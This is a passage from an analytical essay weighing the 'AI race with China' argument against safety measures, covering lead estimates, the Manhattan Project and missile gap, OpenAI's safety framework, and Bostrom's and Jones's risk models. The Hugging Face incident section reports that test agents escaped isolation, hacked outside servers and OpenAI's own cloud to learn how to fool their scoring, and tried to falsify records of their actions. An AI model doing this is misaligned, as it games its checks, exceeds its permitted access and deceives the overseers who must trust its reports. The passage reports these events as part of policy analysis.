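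Even when the gap is measured in months, the estimate depends on the method. New models arrive at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count from the American model that scores just above it, which makes the gap look too short, or from the one just below, which makes it look too long. Trend lines like CAISI's avoid this problem. The choice of tests also matters. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were private. CFR, an American think tank, points out that DeepSeek itself conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper.

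The lead also varies by ability. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. The gap was much larger for some abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. On 41 tasks that involved attacking flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

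All these comparisons use models the testers could access, and developers on both sides may have stronger unreleased ones. An official who follows the rule of slowing down by no more than the lead could reasonably assume a lead of about four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI has measured, and should treat any longer lead as uncertain.

### How much of China's progress is copying

Distillation may explain part of why China has stayed so close. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes campaigns in which, according to Anthropic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

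Neither accusation shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. Arbel and Tokson treat distillation as one of several ways knowledge leaks, alongside published research and openly released models.

The Decoder treats Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation against Moonshot. K3 ranked third in the world for general ability that July, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), so its failure on the hacking tasks needs explaining. A model trained on another model's answers would presumably be weakest where that model refuses to answer, and American companies block many hacking requests. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and the testers estimated K3's overall hacking ability from just one set of 41 tasks.

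Chinese developers can also learn from American ones without distilling their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1, its own model of this kind, four months later.

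An American slowdown would also hold China back if Chinese companies mostly copy American AI, but they could overtake an American industry that stopped if they mostly rely on their own research. So someone who says that China can only copy can't consistently say that it will surge ahead as soon as America slows down.

### What the winner would get

People who talk about winning may mean either military or economic supremacy. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that these goals call for different policies. A country that wants military supremacy should keep its best chips and models away from anyone who might pass them to the rival. A country that wants economic supremacy, as Sacks seems to, should sell its technology as widely as it can. Selling H200 chips to China makes more sense if the goal is economic supremacy than if it is military supremacy.

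Most technologies have no winner in either sense. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors and companies got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. He grants that nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, where the country that is behind has a slightly worse version.

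Alexander makes an exception for AI that improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes enormous. This is the best argument for a decisive advantage, but it requires a very large speedup. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years at today's pace. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage was the Gulf War, in which he estimated the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years. AI would have to speed up military progress about fortyfold to turn six months into 20 years, and the rival would have to stay six months behind without stealing the results. The leader would also have to build the new weapons. Bauschard points out that drones need minerals, factories and trained units, which better test scores don't provide.

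Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would speed up that much or for that long. They expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, with hardware and electricity as the final limits. The leader would then slow down first, and a rival who started the same process a few months later would close the gap. They could be wrong about diminishing returns. CFR says the American lead may already be growing as companies use AI to develop their next models.

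Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted because they depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill. They think AI is different because its ideas spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. But America's largest advantage over China is in computing power, which depends on those same chip-printing machines. That part of the lead could well last, and two months of testing a model wouldn't shrink it.

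A decisive advantage would have to overcome the rival's defences too. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese developers to follow closely behind an American superintelligence, and notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win permanently only by using its advantage to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission, and politicians who promise a lasting victory rarely say they mean any of these.

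The race argument is strongest if AI improves fast enough to give the leader a serious military advantage, yet slowly enough for developers to test each version. Anyone who makes the argument needs evidence that we are in that situation. Alexander thinks the argument fails whether AI improves gradually or leaps ahead overnight. If it improves gradually, being second is tolerable. If it leaps ahead overnight, nobody will have time to correct it between versions, so the winner will probably lose control.

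That evidence would have to be about particular abilities. Bauschard asks what a country leads in, by how much, and for how long. If China could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems couldn't detect the attacks or recover from them, he would count that as a serious advantage. He wouldn't count a one-place lead on a general ranking as one, since it might change with the next release.

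### Two races that officials misjudged

Governments have been wrong about races before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders of a state AI project who wrongly believe they are in an arms race might take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

The Manhattan Project began from a reasonable fear. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The United States spent about $2 billion to build one before Germany did. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would come too late for the war, and kept only a modest research programme. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon.

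The Manhattan Project took on other purposes and continued after its original race with Germany had ended. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. He asked to leave, and was gone by the end of December. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, he wrote, and others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

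The "missile gap" was a mistake about who was ahead. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on closing the gap. In August 1960, American satellites began photographing Soviet territory, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. A month later, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said the United States had dozens of such missiles, and 96 more on submarines. The United States had been ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

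The agencies had relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce, and knew little about what they were producing. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates. Something similar may have happened with AI. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

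Neither case fits AI closely. Germany had given up on a bomb, whereas Chinese companies keep releasing strong models. Satellites can count missile launchers, but they can't show what a data centre is training. Building a missile force also takes years, while a company that already has the chips could switch them to a new purpose within weeks, so even a correct finding that China isn't racing could soon be out of date.

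Officials can also underestimate a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested one on 29 August 1949.

### What to ask about a claimed race

- What is the rival trying to build, and what has it done that shows this?
- Who supplied the evidence, and do they gain if people believe it?
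- Which abilities does the lead concern, how many months is it, and who measured it?
- How much of the rival's progress depends on copying ours?
- What could the winner do that the loser couldn't prevent, and how long would that last?
- If the advantage depends on AI improving itself very fast, how would the winner keep control of it?
- What evidence would show that there is no race, and would the speaker then support the safety measure?

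## Find out what the safety measure costs and what skipping it risks

To judge a safety measure, officials who know roughly how long the lead is still need to know how long the measure would delay development and how much risk it would remove. People who make the race argument seldom give either number. OpenAI is a useful case because reporters, outside researchers and the company itself have published figures about its safety work.

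### Less time for testing

Testers had about six months to look for dangers in GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for some of this work, and that some testers had less than a week with o3, its next major model. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

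OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most serious risks, gives a similar reason. The company could now improve its models more often, so it wanted automated tests for every release, with slower "deep dives" to check that those tests were working. This is reasonable if the faster tests do the same job, since they then save time without adding danger. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests check for abilities that somebody has already thought of, and may miss what a person would find by exploring for longer.

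It is also unclear how much time OpenAI gained from the cuts. While testers examine a finished model, other staff can train the next one, so six months of testing could delay a release by six months but research by much less. A late release matters a great deal to a company competing for customers, but someone who wants America to reach superintelligence before China should care mainly about the delay to research.

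### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, meaning that they took many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

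OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat. They already had the answers they needed,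 but wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, with some small successes.

These findings have limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of events, and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers wrote that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions. They didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack.

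OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the message board, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By then, OpenAI had conceded in its own report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

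None of this shows that OpenAI skipped its safeguards in order to win a race. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This still matters for the race argument, because a company that underestimates its models will also underestimate the danger of skipping a safety measure. If an executive puts the risk at 5% when it is really 15%, the case for speed will look stronger than it is.

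### What the safeguards would have cost

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't using it on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack the systems around them more than a hundredfold.

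Both results probably make the safeguards look more effective than they are, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitoring. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Even so, more than a day's warning might have been enough to stop this attack.

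The new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. OpenAI now requires this monitoring on all its most capable models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If computing power were the only thing holding a company back and monitoring slowed all of its work, ten months of work would take twelve, so the company would lose two months a year. The real loss should be smaller, because much of the company's work doesn't need monitoring and the company can buy more chips.

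After the incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The following table compares these delays with a four-month lead over China, the cautious figure from the previous section.

| Measure | Delay | Compared with a four-month lead | Risk it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of testing, as for GPT-4 | Up to six months for the release; unknown for research | Longer than the lead for the release; unknown for research | Unknown |
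| Monitoring with 20% more computing power | At most about two months a year | At most half the lead each year | Unknown, but might have stopped the July attack |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | About two weeks | About a ninth of the lead | Unknown |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The risk of skipping a safety measure is harder to estimate than the resources the measure requires. Developers can count days and chips, but nobody knows how often an unmonitored test will end in an attack. *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't specify how low the probability must be.

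A developer that cares only about speed may still gain from a safety measure. Suppose a check takes two days and an incident would stop the company's work for two weeks. The check then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than one in seven. This counts only the developer's lost time, not the harm to Hugging Face and everyone else. In the actual incident, OpenAI probably lost more than two weeks. It delayed its next model, Astra, and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. But some of that delay would have happened anyway, because OpenAI was also worried about what Astra could do.

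### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a rule to its *Preparedness Framework* that applies if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

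The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less harm. This differs from the usual race argument because it depends on what the rival has already done, not on what would happen if the rival won. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

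OpenAI says the condition about stronger safeguards is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." If two companies both followed it, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain more careful than the other. But if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with weak ones. Most of the protection would then come from the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. Outsiders would at least learn of the change, because OpenAI has promised to announce it.

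As far as OpenAI's published documents show, the clause was still in place in September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the company's April 2025 announcement of it, which describes the clause and its conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document that covers European Union requirements, also commits the company to keep using the older framework. But OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the older framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, and the rewrite could still change or remove the clause.

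The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August after finding that the model might have reached that level in hacking, and later confirmed that the model had reached it. So the company has stopped work for safety, at least briefly, while competitors carried on.

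### Why dropping rules may weaken security

In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the race argument against safety rules the "Regulation Sacrifice." In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban, America would lose to China. OpenAI told the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." Abiri thinks companies like this language because it frees them from oversight, and politicians because it gives them a simple story.

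Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that security comes first, and asks whether dropping rules would provide it. It would only if the rules slow innovation substantially, the extra speed from dropping them produces a lasting lead, and that lead is worth more than the protection lost.

As evidence that leads don't last, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because American models have stayed several months ahead. Even with that lead, a dangerous ability developed in America may soon exist in China too. A country that repeals a rule to gain a few months may go without it for much longer.

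Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty about what they will be liable for. He compares AI regulation with environmental regulation, citing a review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that every rule is ruinous, but it doesn't settle the question for AI, where a delay too small to matter to a carmaker might matter a great deal.

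Abiri's article is most persuasive on the protection a country loses by dropping safety rules, which he considers over three periods. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which rules on disclosure and liability could limit. Later, AI might guide a small group through making a biological weapon. Screening synthetic DNA orders is one of the few ways to stop such a group, so a government that abandoned screening in the name of security would make an attack easier. In the long term, countries racing to AGI might deploy systems they can't control. In each period, the country that dropped the rules is exposed to the danger whether or not it keeps its lead.

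Some safety measures also protect the lead by making theft harder. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The agents in July obtained passwords and other secrets from inside OpenAI, which suggests that some of the work of controlling AI systems also protects against theft.

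### The reply that slowness adds up

Abiri's opponents can answer that safeguards do slow developers down. OpenAI said that its response to the July attack had come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research." The opponents can add that delays compound, because a company that releases its model late earns less, buys fewer chips and develops its next model more slowly. Investors and talented researchers may then move to a competitor. A rule that delays a company by one month this year could set it back several months by the end of the decade.

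This is a serious objection to measures that keep slowing a company down. If monitoring slowed a company by two months a year and its rival did none, a four-month lead would disappear in two years. A single pause is different because the delay doesn't have to grow. If a company's models double in ability every six months, and it stops for one month and then carries on at the same rate, it will reach every later level of ability one month late. This remains true if its models speed up its research, as long as the pause doesn't leave it with less money, fewer staff or fewer chips than it would otherwise have had.

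If AI had sped up research, a rival that kept going would make more progress during a one-month pause than it would now. The race argument against pausing would therefore be stronger then, but the risk of carrying on would be higher too.

A delay is also less likely to compound if every American company has to accept it, because then none of them loses customers to another.

### The White House accord

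An agreement that tries to keep both speed and safety came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

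1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

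Companies can do most of this work while research continues, so the accord might not slow them down much. It also addresses the fear of losing to a more careless American competitor, since the main competitors signed together. The accord doesn't bind Chinese developers, and no law requires the American ones to comply. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

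Supporters presented the accord as proof that safety and speed are compatible. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," and David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." Amodei signed it too, but told reporters it was only "a start."

Some Democrats had already been asking for more than voluntary promises. In a 2 September letter, Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, told Altman that OpenAI's answers about its security incidents were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had asked for. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had asked whether OpenAI's conduct proved that mandatory requirements were needed. Their complaint bears on the accord's main weakness, which is that a voluntary agreement lets the company decide which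 controls an auditor can examine and therefore judge.

Outside checks have begun at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Such assessors could help estimate how much risk a safeguard removes, which developers rarely publish. But a company that thought it was falling behind could end the arrangement without breaching the accord in a way a court could punish.

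## Decide whose welfare counts, and for how long

To use the expected-value formula, someone has to decide whose welfare to count and how far into the future. Two people who decide this differently can agree on every probability, both call their reasoning utilitarian, and still give opposite advice about a safety measure.

### One country or the whole world

Utilitarianism counts everyone's welfare equally, but much of the rhetoric about the race uses utilitarian language while counting only the people of one country. Bessent speaks of a "calculus," yet he treats a Chinese lead as worse than dangers that would fall on everyone. Cruz's preference for American killer robots is based on who owns them, although ownership would not reduce the harm to their victims.

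This choice can reverse the answer. In the earlier example, skipping the safety measure came out slightly ahead when a safe win by the rival was worth 40, against 100 for a safe win by us. Suppose 40 is what a Chinese win would be worth to Americans, while everyone else would lose only a fifth of what an American win would bring them, so that their figure is 80. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. The impartial value of a safe Chinese win is then

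0.04 × 40 + 0.96 × 80 = 78.4

With this number in the formula, keeping the safety measure scores 85.3 and skipping it scores 82.9, although none of the probabilities has changed. People outside the United States would bear the full harm of a catastrophe but gain little from an American victory, so counting them makes extra risk harder to justify.

A government may have special duties to its own citizens, and most people don't expect a treasury secretary to give foreigners' welfare equal weight. But an official who relies on those duties should say so, and can't also claim to be acting for the good of humanity. Parents may spend more on their own child than on the neighbour's, but this doesn't entitle them to endanger the neighbour's child by speeding. Similarly, a government's duties to its citizens don't entitle it to endanger people in other countries.

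Someone who counts everyone equally could still want America to win. Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship with obedient robots, and Chinese people would be the first to live under it. If a Chinese win would be worth only 40 to everybody, the impartial and national calculations give the same result. Readers can test the argument by asking whether it would persuade a well-informed person in Brazil or Kenya, who has no stake in American leadership for its own sake.

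### Everyone who might ever live

The largest possible sum includes people who don't exist yet. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), begins with a calculation that seems to favour haste. The cluster of galaxies around our own contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each one, 10²³ people could live there at a time. Each century of delay in settling those stars would lose about that many lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

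Bostrom then argued that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save the same amount in expectation, since extinction would lose the whole future. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom concluded that one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

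A delay is good only if it lowers the total risk, including the risk from the rival. In the earlier example, skipping the safety measure raised the total, so someone who takes Bostrom's long view should keep the measure. The exception is a rival whose victory would ruin the future for good. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically curtail" our potential. A dictatorship that could never end would qualify, but one that lasted a thousand years would not, since it would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future. People who use the long view to support racing therefore need evidence that the rival's rule would be permanent.

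The argument also depends on giving future welfare full weight. Economists often discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless future is worth only as much as about 33 years at full value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about four months, rather than ten million years. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting for moral purposes. Their usual reason is that pain is just as bad if it happens later.

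### Only the people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to build superintelligence by counting only the welfare of people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom had said in 2003 that anyone who holds this view should care more about speed, because people now alive can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

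His simplest model has three steps:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that rate for life would live about 1,400 years.
3. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. That is true for any x below about 97%.

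The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off falls to 33%. It also falls if people care less about distant years, or if each extra year of life is worth less to them than the one before. Bostrom models both, using a discount rate of 3% and a moderate degree of diminishing returns taken from health economics. Applying his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching gives these cut-offs:

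| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, all years count equally | 97% |
| 60 years of life, all years count equally | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 35% |
| The same, with life also twice as good | 61% |

Discounting lowers the acceptable risk here because the benefit, a long life, lies far in the future. It raises the acceptable risk when the danger is far off instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that, with discounting, gains from faster growth now may outweigh later extinction, even if it is certain. Anyone who discounts the future when making this argument should therefore say whether they expect the benefits or the danger to come first.

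### When to stop waiting

Never building superintelligence is rarely the alternative to building it now, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research continues. A year's wait lowers the risk of launching, but some people die during it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ the yearly chance afterwards, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula shows that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

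(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

He sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the stopping point is about 19%. People would wait 9.4 years if the risk started at 50%, and eight months if it started at 20%. Discounting at 3% lowers the stopping point to 15% and lengthens the waits to 11.3 and 2.6 years.

These waits are probably too short, because the model assumes a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. That gives the right life expectancy, but it also means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people die when they are old, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Using the real death rate lowers the stopping point from 19% to about 6%, though it would rise gradually as today's population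 aged.

The same death rate can be used to check the humanitarian version of the race argument. If superintelligence could prevent every death in the world from its first day, a month's delay would lead to about five million deaths, or about 0.06% of humanity. Even on this generous assumption, and counting only people alive today, the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Andreessen is right that delay can have victims, but a modest gain in safety would outweigh them.

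In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to develop a finished system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because he expects safety research to go fastest once developers have that system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for such a pause, since the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government bans, which might push the work to less cooperative countries or last too long. He doesn't address whether one country would benefit more by developing the system first, so the paper doesn't support the claim that America in particular must win.

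### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to what Bostrom left out. Bostrom's paper leaves future generations to later work, which Häggström fears may never appear if someone acts on the first half of the analysis. The paper also considers how long and how well people live, but not what they want. Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions their consent.

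Bostrom responded to similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but thinks it's worth working out what follows from one view at a time. He added that counting everyone alive already includes more people than governments do, since they "care relatively little" about people in other countries. A critic answered that governments also plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, which they wouldn't do if they were indifferent to human extinction. Both observations seem right, since governments favour their own living citizens, but few voters would be content to be the last generation.

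Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. The objection is fair against the simplest model, though earlier generations had no technology that offered much of a chance. Other commenters noted that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He does model what would happen if it did, and agrees that it would make a longer wait worthwhile. The simplest model also leaves out outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

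Bostrom notes in a footnote to his paper that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and the first is worse if we care at all about future generations, because it would probably leave no one to have children. Quoting the 97% as an argument for racing ignores Bostrom's statement that the simple model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable.

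### How much risk is wealth worth?

Politicians promise prosperity more often than they promise thousand-year lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. He drew no firm conclusion about AI itself, because nobody knows the real risk, but his model shows which assumptions matter most.

In the 2023 working-paper version, Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, and that each of those years carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption matters less. They should run the AI until

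value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10, so people should continue until a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones first assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The ratio then rises so slowly that people have to become 55 times richer before they stop. That takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction over those years is about one in three.

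His second case assumes that extra consumption loses its value faster, so that welfare approaches a ceiling however rich people get. In this case, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster still, they should accept only a 2% risk. In the 4% case, people today already have six-sevenths of the greatest welfare that money could bring them, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction if the alternative was to stay as rich as they are now.

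The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, at six times consumption, so under any of these assumptions about welfare, people shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones's simple model also assumes no growth without AI. In Tom Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma*, which allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year, the best length of time to run the AI falls in one case from 37 years to 15.

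Jones finds one important exception: AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, and they are "in the same units" as the lives that extinction would take. Large risks can then become worthwhile, much as they do for Bostrom. A politician who wants to justify a high risk should therefore argue from medical benefits rather than growth, and have some evidence that those benefits will come.

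Counting everyone's welfare equally doesn't always favour caution either. Jones notes that extra consumption is worth most to the poor, who might reasonably accept a gamble that a rich person would refuse. Bostrom says the same of people who are old or ill. An official in a rich country who rejects all risk may be protecting a comfortable life that most of the world doesn't have. But this is a reason to speed up AI that will help the poor, the old and the ill, and winning a race with China would help them only if the winner shared the benefits.

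### Does it matter whether future people are human?

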